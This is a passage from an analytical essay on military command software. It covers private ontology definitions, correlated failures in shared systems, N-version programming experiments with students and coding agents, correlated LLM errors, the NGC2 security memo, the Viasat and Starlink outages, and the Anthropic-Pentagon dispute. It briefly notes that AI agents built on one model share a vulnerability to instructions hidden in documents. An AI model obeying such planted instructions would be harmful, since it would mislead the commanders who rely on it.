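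The modular open systems approach (MOSA) governs how components connect and exchange data, but Kamien argues that two platforms can fully comply with it and still use private definitions of "threat", "readiness" or the point at which a crisis is escalating. Suppliers often treat those definitions as their intellectual property, and software engineers with little military or regional experience may write them. Once the platform flags something as a threat, that label appears in briefings and shapes what commanders discuss. Commanders can debate the options on the screen without noticing that someone else decided what would appear there.

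One of Kamien's examples is a platform with a threshold for "pre-crisis signalling", meaning the activity that tends to come before an attack. Its designers based the threshold on one adversary's habits. When a different adversary starts moving forces, the platform shows green, while an experienced analyst would say amber. The analyst may be right, but can't show the commander which assumption is wrong, because the supplier keeps the definition secret.

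Definitions can also change without anyone deciding to change them. An AI coding assistant tidying up a program might merge two thresholds that look redundant but have different meanings in doctrine (the military's official guidance on how to operate). Each change is small, and the interface still works. Retraining a model causes the same problem when a score of 0.9 no longer means what it did, but merging thresholds changes the category itself.

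Kamien's argument is strongest as a warning, because it relies on experience and hypothetical cases and doesn't name an operation that went wrong because of a supplier's definition. The article also names a different Palantir product, Gotham, and doesn't show how Maven defines anything. Public information about Maven's development partly contradicts the picture of engineers working alone. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps tested each version and asked for changes, and Probasco reports that the system follows accepted Army doctrine and decision-making procedures.

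Given that history, another risk is that definitions that suited one corps, practising one kind of mission, may have spread to headquarters with other missions. Users who can build their own functions may also introduce definitions that nobody else knows about. In both cases the military wrote or helped write the definition, but nobody has the job of checking it across the whole force.

### Three systems and one word

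Kamien mentions that three programs may define "readiness" in three ways. Suppose three systems report on a corps's artillery batteries, which have ten guns each. The maintenance system counts a battery as ready if at least eight guns work, the personnel system if trained soldiers fill at least 80 percent of the battery's posts, and the transport system if the battery can deploy within 72 hours.

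| Battery | Guns working | Posts filled | Hours to deploy | Maintenance system | Personnel system | Transport system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 95% | 48 | Ready | Ready | Ready |
| B | 8 | 70% | 60 | Ready | Not ready | Ready |
| C | 9 | 90% | 96 | Ready | Ready | Not ready |
| D | 6 | 85% | 48 | Not ready | Ready | Ready |
| E | 9 | 75% | 120 | Ready | Not ready | Not ready |
| F | 8 | 85% | 96 | Ready | Ready | Not ready |
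| Total ready | | | | 5 | 4 | 3 |

All three systems use the same interface, which gives a battery's name and marks it "ready" or "not ready". Every message is valid, and all three systems would pass a test of the interface.

Suppose the corps commander wants to know how many batteries can fire tonight from where they are. They need working guns and trained crews, but not transport, so the answer is three (A, C and F). The transport system also gives a total of three, but for A, B and D. A staff officer who compared only the totals would think the transport system had answered the question, and might send the order to two batteries that lack either crews or guns.

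Even after the three systems move onto one platform, someone has to write a rule for combining their reports. If one "ready" report is enough to count a battery as ready, the map will show six ready batteries. If all three systems have to agree, it will show one. Either way, the commander sees a single number that depends on a choice an engineer may have made quickly.

The number of batteries counted as ready can also change while the batteries stay the same. If someone raises the transport threshold from 72 hours to 96, batteries C and F now count as ready and the total rises from three to five. A commander with no record of the change would naturally conclude that the corps had improved.

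A better design would keep the original measurements and the time of each report, and calculate readiness separately for each purpose. "Can fire tonight" and "can deploy within 72 hours" would be two fields, each with its own published definition. This follows Kamien's advice to build an ontology from the questions commanders need answered instead of modelling military concepts in the abstract. It takes more work than a single "ready" field, but staff can see which kind of readiness each field measures.

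Kamien would also attach an expiry date to important facts. A building that was a military facility when an analyst labelled it may since have become a school. If the category "military facility" required a date by which someone had to check again, the platform could keep expired labels out of strike plans. The software for this is simple, but a military that doesn't control the ontology has to ask its supplier to add the field.

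### What Congress did about ontologies

President Trump signed the defence authorisation act for 2026 on 18 December 2025 (White House, *CONGRESSIONAL BILL S. 1071 SIGNED INTO LAW*, 2025). Section 1504 creates a Data Ontology Governance Working Group for the whole defence department to improve interoperability, information sharing and decisions (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

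Kamien says the group's job is to set baseline standards for ontologies under the department's chief data officer. In March 2026 its work was at an early stage and did not yet cover the command platforms that worry Kamien most. Neither account mentions a power to make a supplier change the definitions in a platform already in use. Without that power, the group could publish a definition of readiness that never reaches Maven's users.

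Since 2019 the department has been trying to link command systems across its services and, later, its allies, an effort it calls Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. GAO found in April 2025 that the department still had no framework for this work. In Section 1509, Congress has now limited the effort's funding until the Secretary of Defense provides a framework for guiding investments and measuring progress. Maven's rapid growth partly fills the gap, since commands that use the same product gain a common way of working before anyone has agreed on one.

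### Turning doctrine into definitions

The US military already has an official vocabulary, published in its joint doctrine, and researchers have tried to make software use it. The Joint Doctrine Ontology, a 2010s project, translated definitions from joint publications into machine-readable form. Kamien wants new military ontologies to follow its example and build on the Basic Formal Ontology, a short list of general categories, such as objects and processes, under which specialists place their own terms.

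Engineers would write the definitions in two standard languages, the Resource Description Framework and the Web Ontology Language. The first records each fact as a statement with three parts, such as "Battery C", "has working guns", "9". The second adds rules, so that software can infer that a howitzer is a weapon or detect that someone has listed the same vehicle as both destroyed and available. Because both languages are public, the definitions could move from one supplier's product to another's, although each product would still need software to use them.

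According to Kamien, the project, a proof of concept, showed that the approach works and what makes it hard. Doctrine leaves room for judgement on purpose. Joint doctrine describes readiness, in essence, as the ability of forces to fight and meet the demands of their assigned missions. An officer can apply that to a battery with six working guns by thinking about the mission. For a program to do the same, someone has to specify which mission, by what time, and whether six guns are enough. At present, the supplier's engineers often do this.

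Kamien proposes a Joint Ontology Board made up of operators, intelligence officers, engineers and outside scholars who study crises. The board could inspect suppliers' ontologies, approve definitions and thresholds, and require a log of all changes so that officials could reverse any of them. AI outputs would have to pass through the approved ontology before reaching a person.

### The case for the supplier's model

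The best argument for leaving definitions to Palantir is that people already use its model every day. A board would have to write its own while the department fights wars, and the department's record with joint frameworks gives little reason to expect quick work. If a command platform had 2,000 definitions and a board settled five a week, the board would need nearly eight years to finish. In that time, developers releasing a new version every 90 days would have changed the software more than 30 times.

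A committee also tends to reach agreement by being vague. If the Army wants readiness to mean 72 hours and the Navy wants ten days, they can both accept "within an appropriate period", which no program can calculate. An engineer who has to deliver working software on a deadline will at least choose a number, which users can challenge more easily than a vague phrase.

Shared definitions can, however, last for two decades without a single supplier owning them. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security began a shared vocabulary for exchanging government data in 2005. FedScoop reports that specialists govern it by field, including military operations, and that it has since become an international open standard. *Unifying Frameworks for Interoperable Data*, from the research organisation CUBRC, describes another candidate, the Common Core Ontology, which is a set of general terms that CUBRC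 developed based on international standards. A board would therefore not have to start from nothing. But these vocabularies mainly help organisations exchange and combine data, and it is much easier to agree on what a "vehicle" is than on when a movement of vehicles becomes a threat.

The board would need less time if it skipped most of the ontology, such as how a platform classifies fuel trucks or office buildings, and reviewed only the definitions that can trigger a strike, an alert or a claim that a unit is ready. If there are 50 of these, a board that settles five a week could finish in ten weeks, starting from the supplier's existing wording. The supplier would keep its code and go on changing everything else at its usual speed.

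Kamien accepts that the military may have to depend to some extent on commercial platforms, and the narrower board is compatible with that. Its main drawback would be delay. When an enemy changes tactics, a corps may want a new threshold within hours, and people could die while it waits a week for a committee. The board would need to let commanders change a definition locally at once, provided that the platform marks the change on every screen that uses it and records who made it.

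## When does sharing turn one fault into many?

A badly chosen threshold in a shared ontology misleads every headquarters that uses it, even though nothing has broken. Sharing can also multiply more ordinary faults, such as crashes, break-ins and lost connections. It does so in three ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Ten brigades might run the same map display program on ten unconnected servers. If the program crashes whenever a report carries the date 29 February, all ten displays will crash on the same day. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several systems fail together because they share a flaw or a dependency. A published specification can also contain the flaw, in which case ten suppliers who each wrote their own code may all reproduce it.

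A fault can also spread from one place to another. An intruder who steals an officer's login in one brigade may use it to enter the next, or one brigade's software may send out a false target report that the other nine copy onto their maps. Faults spread this way only when systems are connected and the receiving system accepts whatever it is sent.

Ten brigades whose own equipment works can lose their maps at once if the server they share stops. That server is a single point of failure, a component whose loss stops everything that depends on it. The brigades can't prevent this by looking after their own equipment.

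| How one fault reaches many units | What the units share | What limits the damage | What doesn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common flaw | A specification or a program | Different software | A second copy of the same program |
| Spread along connections | Links, and trust in what arrives | Barriers and checks between units | A backup on the same network |
| Loss of a hub | One server, network or service | A second route, or software that works offline | Better software on the units |

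A fault that spreads between systems dies out if each affected system passes it to fewer than one other on average. If each system has ten connections and the fault crosses each with a probability of 0.05, the first system passes it to 0.5 others on average, those pass it to 0.25 more, and so on, for a total of about two affected systems, including the first. At a probability of 0.15, each system passes the fault to 1.5 others on average, and it can spread across the force.

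### Ten systems or one

If ten brigades have separate command systems, each down 1 percent of the time, an average of 0.1 brigades are without a system at any moment. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten systems are down at once is 0.01^10, or 10^-20.

If all ten brigades share one system that has better engineers and is down only 0.5 percent of the time, the average loss halves to 0.05 brigades. But every failure takes down all ten at once, for a total of about 44 hours a year.

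If the harm from outages simply adds up, the shared system is better. But ten outages at once usually do more harm than ten at different times, because a brigade whose system has failed can borrow a neighbour's map or hand over its drones, and nobody can help when all ten are down. If one brigade's outage does 1 unit of harm and an outage of all ten does C units, the average harm is 0.1 with separate systems and 0.005 × C with the shared one. These are equal when C is 20, so sharing is worthwhile unless ten outages at once are more than twice as bad as ten at different times.

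The shared system looks worse once an enemy can attack it. If 44 hours of downtime fell at random over a year, most would come when little was happening, but an attacker who has found a way to switch the system off will wait until it is needed most.

The separate systems are also less safe than they look, because the figure of 10^-20 is not credible. At that probability, someone who checked all ten systems every second would expect to find them all down about once in three trillion years, so no test could confirm it. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent where the required reliability is extremely high. If the ten brigades use the same operating system, and a flaw that takes down all ten together causes one hundredth of each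 system's downtime, the probability of losing all ten is at least 0.0001. That is still one fiftieth of the probability with the shared system.

### Why a second backup may add little

Say a brigade has two backup radio links, and each fails 1 percent of the time when needed. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001.

Suppose, though, that a tenth of each link's failures have a common cause, such as a signaller loading the wrong encryption keys into both. That cause disables both links with probability 0.001. Each link also fails for unrelated reasons with probability 0.009, and these failures coincide with probability 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.000081. The probability of losing both links is about 0.0011, eleven times the original estimate.

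Adding a third link with the same weakness would only lower the figure to 0.0010. Halving the share of failures with a common cause would lower it to about 0.0006 without a third link, so the brigade should spend its money on finding out what the links have in common.

The same arithmetic applies to dividing the brigades between two shared platforms. In the table, splitting the engineers raises each platform's downtime to 1 percent.

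| Arrangement | Average number of brigades down | Probability that all ten are down |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate systems, independent | 0.1 | 10^-20 |
| One shared system | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Two shared systems, independent | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Two shared systems, a tenth of failures in common | 0.1 | 0.0011 |

Using two platforms instead of one makes a total loss nearly five times less likely, even when some failures affect both, but it doubles the average loss.

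### The case against a software monoculture

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), written by seven security specialists, makes the best-known argument for variety. It objects to the dominance of Microsoft's Windows, which by one estimate made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. It separates redundancy (having spare copies) from diversity (having different kinds). Spare copies protect well against random faults but not against an attack that spreads, because the attack can reach every copy through the same flaw. The Slammer worm spread widely through a flaw for which a patch had existed for six months.

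Geer and his co-authors proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50 percent of the computers in a government or a critical industry. The spreading example shows why such a cap could do more than halve the damage. When each compromised system passes the fault to 1.5 others, the fault can reach every system. If half of those neighbours run a different product without the flaw, each compromised system passes it to only 0.75 others, and the fault dies out after reaching about four systems on average. The cap is much weaker against an attacker who can use several flaws, as the Nimda virus did with five.

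Geer and colleagues paired their proposed cap with a requirement for standards-based interoperability, since an organisation can mix products only if they can exchange information. A common interface can therefore make it practical for an army to use a variety of products, but it doesn't create variety if everyone buys the same one.

The trade association that published the report had campaigned against Microsoft, though its authors reached their conclusions independently. A stronger objection is that variety makes a force harder to shut down but can make its secrets easier to steal. Imagine two command products, each with a 10 percent chance this year of containing a flaw that an enemy can use. If the force uses only one, the enemy has a 10 percent chance of being able to shut down the whole force. Using both cuts that to 1 percent if the flaws are independent. But if secret plans are stored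 on both products, the enemy needs a way into only one of them, and the chance of that rises from 10 to 19 percent.

*Monopoly Considered Harmful* (Geer, 2003) draws a comparison with nature, where the richest ecosystems are the most diverse and monocultures need ever more fertiliser and energy. The comparison leaves out a drawback of diversity that matters to armies. Different military systems have to exchange target reports, and people have to retrain when they move from one system to another.

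### Separately written programs can share mistakes

If two suppliers write their own code to the same specification, it seems reasonable to expect their programs to fail at different times. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 with a simplified anti-missile system, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran every program on the same million cases and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

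Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99 percent of cases. The researchers used each program's own failure rate, p, to calculate how often two or more would fail on the same case by chance. The probability that none fails is P0 = (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − p27). The probability that exactly one fails, P1, is the sum of P0 × p/(1 − p) over all the programs. The probability of a joint failure is therefore 1 − P0 − P1, which comes to about 126 joint failures over a million cases. The researchers counted 1,255, and in two of those cases eight programs failed together.

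Many of the shared mistakes were in the geometry. To decide whether three points lie on a line, a program can measure the angle they form, which should be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and programs from both universities shared them.

The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of the multi-version method criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had never claimed the method was useless, only that its reliability might be lower than the theory predicted. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams work would do little to prevent shared faults.

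Four decades later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. The researchers gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Across a million cases, the programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Among programs in the same language, joint failures ranged from 17 times the number expected by chance for Python to 155 times for Pascal.

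The most common fault was again in the geometry. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest circle that contains them, which is about as wide as the line is long. Programs written by different companies' models in different languages made this mistake on the same inputs. Ambiguous wording caused a smaller group of shared errors.

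Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues took every possible trio of programs and accepted the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. One very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, accounted for more than half of the average for single programs, and two sound programs can outvote it. But voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and some trios still failed on 419 inputs.

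Both experiments weaken the idea that separate implementations of an open standard fail independently. Two brigades with separately written displays are safer than two with the same display, but less safe than they would be if the displays' faults were independent, because many programmers make mistakes on the hardest parts of a specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that earlier research on AI-written code measured how often it was correct and how varied it was, neither of which shows whether programs fail together. A standards body could run rival products on the same difficult messages and examine every disagreement. This would cost little, but it wouldn't find the cases where all the products are wrong in the same way.

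### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in pairs, measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, where each question had three wrong answers, the models agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On another leaderboard of 349 models, where questions usually had nine wrong answers, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

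Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, which would mark accurate models wrong on the same questions. Those mistakes are unlikely to explain all of it, because Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared 20 models' ratings of job applicants with their own ratings.

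They then simulated 20 employers filling the same job, each interviewing the quarter of applicants that a randomly chosen model ranked highest. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if the employers had chosen at random. Some of the 20 percent must have been poor candidates whom any careful employer would reject, so the gap exaggerates the effect. But the simulation shows how 20 organisations that think they are making separate judgements could all miss the same person or camouflaged vehicle.

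Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that organisations may each act sensibly in choosing the same model while the group ends up worse off, a problem known as algorithmic monoculture. In a simplified military version, two headquarters search the same area for vehicles. Model A finds 70 percent of them and model B finds 60 percent. Each headquarters does better with A, but if both use it, they find the same 70 percent. If one used A and the other B, and the models' errors were independent, they would find 88 percent between them (1 − 0.3 × 0.4), but they would also have two sets of false alarms to check.

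This question is now important for the Pentagon because its general AI service, GenAI.mil, has many AI agents. Agents that run on the same model can have different instructions, documents and tools, so some mistakes will be limited to one agent. An agent that reads last month's fuel report will get the current fuel level wrong, while the others may not. But the agents share the model's gaps in knowledge and its vulnerability to instructions hidden in documents, and when the supplier changes the model, all of them change.

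Having several agents vote therefore helps less when they run copies of the same model. Suppose each agent misreads 10 percent of images. If their errors were independent, a majority of five agents would be wrong on about 0.9 percent of images. If half of each agent's errors come from flaws in the model that mislead every copy, the majority would be wrong on about 5.1 percent. A hundred copies would still be wrong on about 5 percent, so an officer who sees a hundred agents agree has little more evidence than one who sees five agree.

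A mixture of models from several companies would do better, though by less than the number of companies suggests. The findings also count against using one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates the answers of less accurate models that make the same mistakes it does. A human analyst or a different kind of sensor has to find the vehicles that both models miss.

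### The Army's warning about its own prototype

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) system keeps its data in one common store. The US Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025) describes four layers: transport, infrastructure, data and applications. In July 2025 a team led by Anduril received $99.6 million to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division within 11 months.

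On 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, a senior Army technology official, wrote in an internal memo that the prototype should be treated as "very high risk". According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' U.S. army memo*, Chiulli wrote that any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, regardless of clearance or job, and that no log recorded what users did. Some applications from other companies had not been through an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious code flaws, and three others each had over 200 flaws that reviewers still had to assess. Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, adds that Chiulli saw an apparent rush to add capabilities without proper oversight.

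Anduril replied that the memo gave an outdated picture and that the problems had been dealt with in the normal course of development. Palantir, its partner, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the review had helped the Army sort and reduce the risks. He added that many issues took only days or weeks to fix and that perhaps one application still had vulnerabilities (Stone, 2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' US Army memo*).

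These replies don't contradict the memo. Palantir's reply covered its own product, while Chiulli's complaint was largely about who could see what and about other companies' applications. Garciga's account is plausible, since prototype reviews are meant to find such problems. But it comes from the organisation buying the system, and neither the Army nor the companies have published the evidence.

Access rules matter so much here because each application gives an intruder another possible way in. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the system combined more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers. If each of 40 applications had an independent 1 percent chance of being compromised in a year, there would be a 33 percent chance that at least one was. Under the access rules that Chiulli described, an intruder in the weakest application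 might reach everything, whereas proper barriers would limit the intruder to what that application needs, such as weather data.

The Army has since added such barriers. Officials told Axios that the Army scans every application's code and assesses its risk before it enters the system, and that scanning continues while soldiers use it. During testing, the monitoring software detected one application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it while staff investigated. This is good evidence that the barrier can work against a fault that causes unusual behavior, but it doesn't show whether the barrier would stop a careful intruder who behaves like an ordinary user.

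DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) reports that some soldiers at the same exercise temporarily lost access to parts of the platform because of poor connections, and that equipment overheated in the desert. Other soldiers kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use their tablets. The whiteboards are the most independent backup in this account, since they share no software, network or battery with the platform.

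For a time the Army also had a second data layer. The U.S. Army's *Army announces additional competitive award for Next Generation Command and Control* (2025) describes a $26 million agreement with Lockheed Martin, which tested its version with the 25th Infantry Division. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril's version as the common baseline, and Lockheed now helps implement it. Applications will stay more varied than the data layer. Ceder's *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026) reports that in October the Army awarded $93.6 million to nine companies to build them.

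A flaw in one application will therefore affect the units that use it, while a flaw in the data layer could affect every unit. There are still good reasons to use a single data layer. Two would need two teams of engineers and a gateway between them, which would lose some of the data's meaning. An Army leader quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* argues that the biggest risk is moving too slowly. A brigade that waits three years for a safer system spends those years with the old ones, which have their own faults. But the need for speed is a better reason to choose one layer now than to have no alternative later.

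### Two satellite networks in Ukraine

On 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an attacker disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Viasat's satellite broadband service* (2022) attributes the attack to Russian military intelligence.

The attacker got in through a badly configured remote-access device and reached the part of the network used to manage the modems, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022). From there, the attacker sent ordinary management commands that overwrote data the modems needed to connect. Most of the active modems in Ukraine and many elsewhere in Europe dropped off the network, the bulk of them within about 45 minutes. Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems by the end of March.

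The modems carried out the management network's commands, as designed. An intruder can use a channel meant for repairing every modem at once to break them all, and the Air Force's plan to update its whole uncrewed fleet together needs the same kind of channel.

The attack affected only the section of the network that another company ran for Viasat, which served mainly households. Government customers on the same satellite kept their service because Viasat managed them separately. The damage spread through the shared management network rather than the shared satellite.

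The effect of the Viasat hack on Ukraine's forces is disputed. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first described a "really huge loss in communications", which reporters took to mean military communications. In Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, Zhora later said that the forces relied mainly on landlines and used satellites as a backup, so they could still coordinate. Critics replied that landlines do not reach soldiers at the front. The Carnegie Endowment calls an effect on front-line communications plausible but unconfirmed. The hack also cut the remote connection to about 6,000 German wind turbines, which kept running because they didn't need it.

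By 2025 Ukraine's forces depended much more heavily on satellites. They had received more than 50,000 terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which they preferred because it had resisted jamming and spying. On 24 July Starlink failed along the entire front for about two and a half hours. The cause was a fault in the software that runs Starlink's core network, not an attack, and the terminals themselves were in working order. Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (2025) reports that drone crews flew missions without video and that one commander postponed several operations.

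Two and a half hours is 0.03 percent of a year. By that measure, Starlink was far more reliable than the better-kept shared system in the ten-brigade example, and probably more reliable than anything Ukraine could have built in wartime. The outage still cut video along the whole front at once. The Insider's *Starlink outage along front lines disrupts Ukrainian military operations* describes a second failure, which lasted about half an hour.

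Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, responded to the July outage by calling for more varied means of communication. Oleksandr Dmitriev, whose company collects video from thousands of drone crews, wanted local systems that work without the internet. Dmitriev's remedy is more thorough, because a second internet provider would not help a crew whose software runs only on a distant cloud server. But a local system shows only what nearby crews see. A sensible design would use the shared picture when it is available and keep enough on the crew's own computer to finish the mission when it isn't.

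### Does openness help attackers?

Program officials told GAO that published interfaces may help adversaries. Their worry is reasonable, because an enemy with the specification knows which messages a system accepts and can look for ones it handles badly. The argument for openness is that friendly experts can look for the same flaws.

Neither argument applies much to the Viasat attack, which used a configuration mistake and genuine commands. Where a flaw lies in the design, the outcome depends on who finds it first, so publishing a specification improves security only when capable people on the defenders' side read it. If attackers and defenders would each find a given flaw at a rate of once in ten years, attackers have a 50 percent chance of being first. If publication doubles the attackers' rate and triples the defenders', that chance falls to 40 percent. If it doubles the attackers' rate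 but raises the defenders' by only half, because few outsiders care about an obscure military interface, the chance rises to 57 percent.

Geer and colleagues add another reason to publish interfaces. They argue that modules which must exchange data with unfamiliar modules get more attention to security than those designed to communicate only within their own family. An engineer who knows that any supplier may connect has to consider what happens when a message is wrong, while one whose program receives data from a single trusted source may never do so.

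TETRA, a radio standard used by police forces, emergency services and some militaries, shows the limits of secrecy. Its interface was public, but for more than 25 years only companies that signed confidentiality agreements could see its encryption algorithms. In 2023 researchers at the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue reported recovering the algorithms from a radio they had bought. One was far weaker than the length of its keys suggested. ETSI, the European standards body responsible, pointed to the export controls that governed the design, and later published the algorithms. Secrecy had prevented review by independent experts, who would probably have objected early, but anyone with a radio and enough patience could still recover the algorithms. Armies should expect enemies to do the same with captured equipment.

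HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. It was designed to resist quantum computers, and its public design had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, the company's Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher found an attack that effectively halved its key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. PostQuantum.com reported that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so nobody had to replace it. Openness helps most when a design is published before deployment, because defenders can then drop a flawed design with little disruption and attackers have no deployed system to exploit.

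Anthropic and OpenAI's announcement of 5 December 2026 is harder for both sides of the argument. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* names no algorithms, describes no immediate threat to the public, and says that newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record.

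Internet cryptography is mostly public, so these weaknesses had survived years of open scrutiny. Being open and widely used therefore doesn't prove that an algorithm is safe, but that doesn't make secret algorithms safer. If AI can find flaws that generations of experts missed in public designs, it can also find flaws in a secret design once someone has extracted it from a captured device, and fewer experts will have had a chance to correct the secret design beforehand. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too.

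Cheap AI review also means that an armed force no longer has to rely on volunteers to review an obscure military standard. For roughly what the HAWK work cost, it could have a model search a new interface for flaws before any supplier builds to it, and repeat the search whenever a better model appears. The enemy can do the same, so the advantage goes to whichever side searches first and can replace a broken part quickly.

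Secrecy still has uses. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods while users of the affected cryptography move to something else, and giving users that time is a sound reason to keep a newly discovered flaw quiet temporarily. Armies also have good reason to hide their encryption keys, their radio frequencies, and which units run which version of the software, all of which they can change within days if an enemy learns them. They can't change a specification that thousands of devices will use for decades that quickly, so its designers should assume that the enemy has a copy.

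## What happens when a shared supplier is removed, withdraws or answers to another government?

A company can end a contract, a court can uphold a ban, or a government can order its forces to stop using a shared product. Every unit that relies on the product then loses it, even if the servers still work, and engineers cannot restore it. In 2026 the US military gradually lost a system this way when its leaders removed Claude, Anthropic's language model, from their classified networks.

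### How the department came to rely on one model

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks through the layer of its software that connects language models to Maven. CSIS reports that Anthropic was the first developer to deploy frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, on those networks. According to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and had a July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon's AI office worth up to $200 million. Claude powered Maven's language features, and American forces reportedly used it in the war with Iran.

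No rival was ready to take over. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, admitted in May 2026 that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". According to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026), he explained that connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work, so officials could not simply turn on others. In September he called relying on one vendor a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because the model might just as easily have fallen behind its competitors.

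### Two limits and a deadline

The department's terms for Claude were looser than those for commercial customers. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the prohibitions.

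In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's general AI service. Officials wanted a new contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, justified the limit on lethal autonomous warfare by saying that Claude was not reliable enough for it and that a mistake could be very grave. He justified the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, an official may lawfully read one person's public posts, but a model could combine the posts, purchases and movements of millions of people into profiles.

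The government's main objection was that a company should not set military policy. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes Michael telling CBS News that the military's rules could not be "in the hands of one private company". Michael also had practical worries. By his account, Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. Supporters of the government's position, such as Thayer (2026) in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, stress the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system.

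The objection to the phone call is strong, since a commander under missile attack can't wait for a company to answer. It is weaker against a written limit known beforehand, because commanders routinely plan around the limits of their equipment. Whether a company's refusal to sell for a particular use amounts to a veto depends mostly on how many suppliers the buyer has. A department with one approved model has to accept the limit or lose the model. If it had three, it could give that work to another supplier and keep Claude for the rest.

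On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the department would either designate the company a supply chain risk or obtain Claude without the company's limits under the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply essential goods. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that the company is a danger and the other that it is indispensable.

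Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of Defense. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on contract wording. Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) reported later that month that some government leaders still wanted Anthropic's AI for warfighting and cyber defence.

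### How long the replacement took

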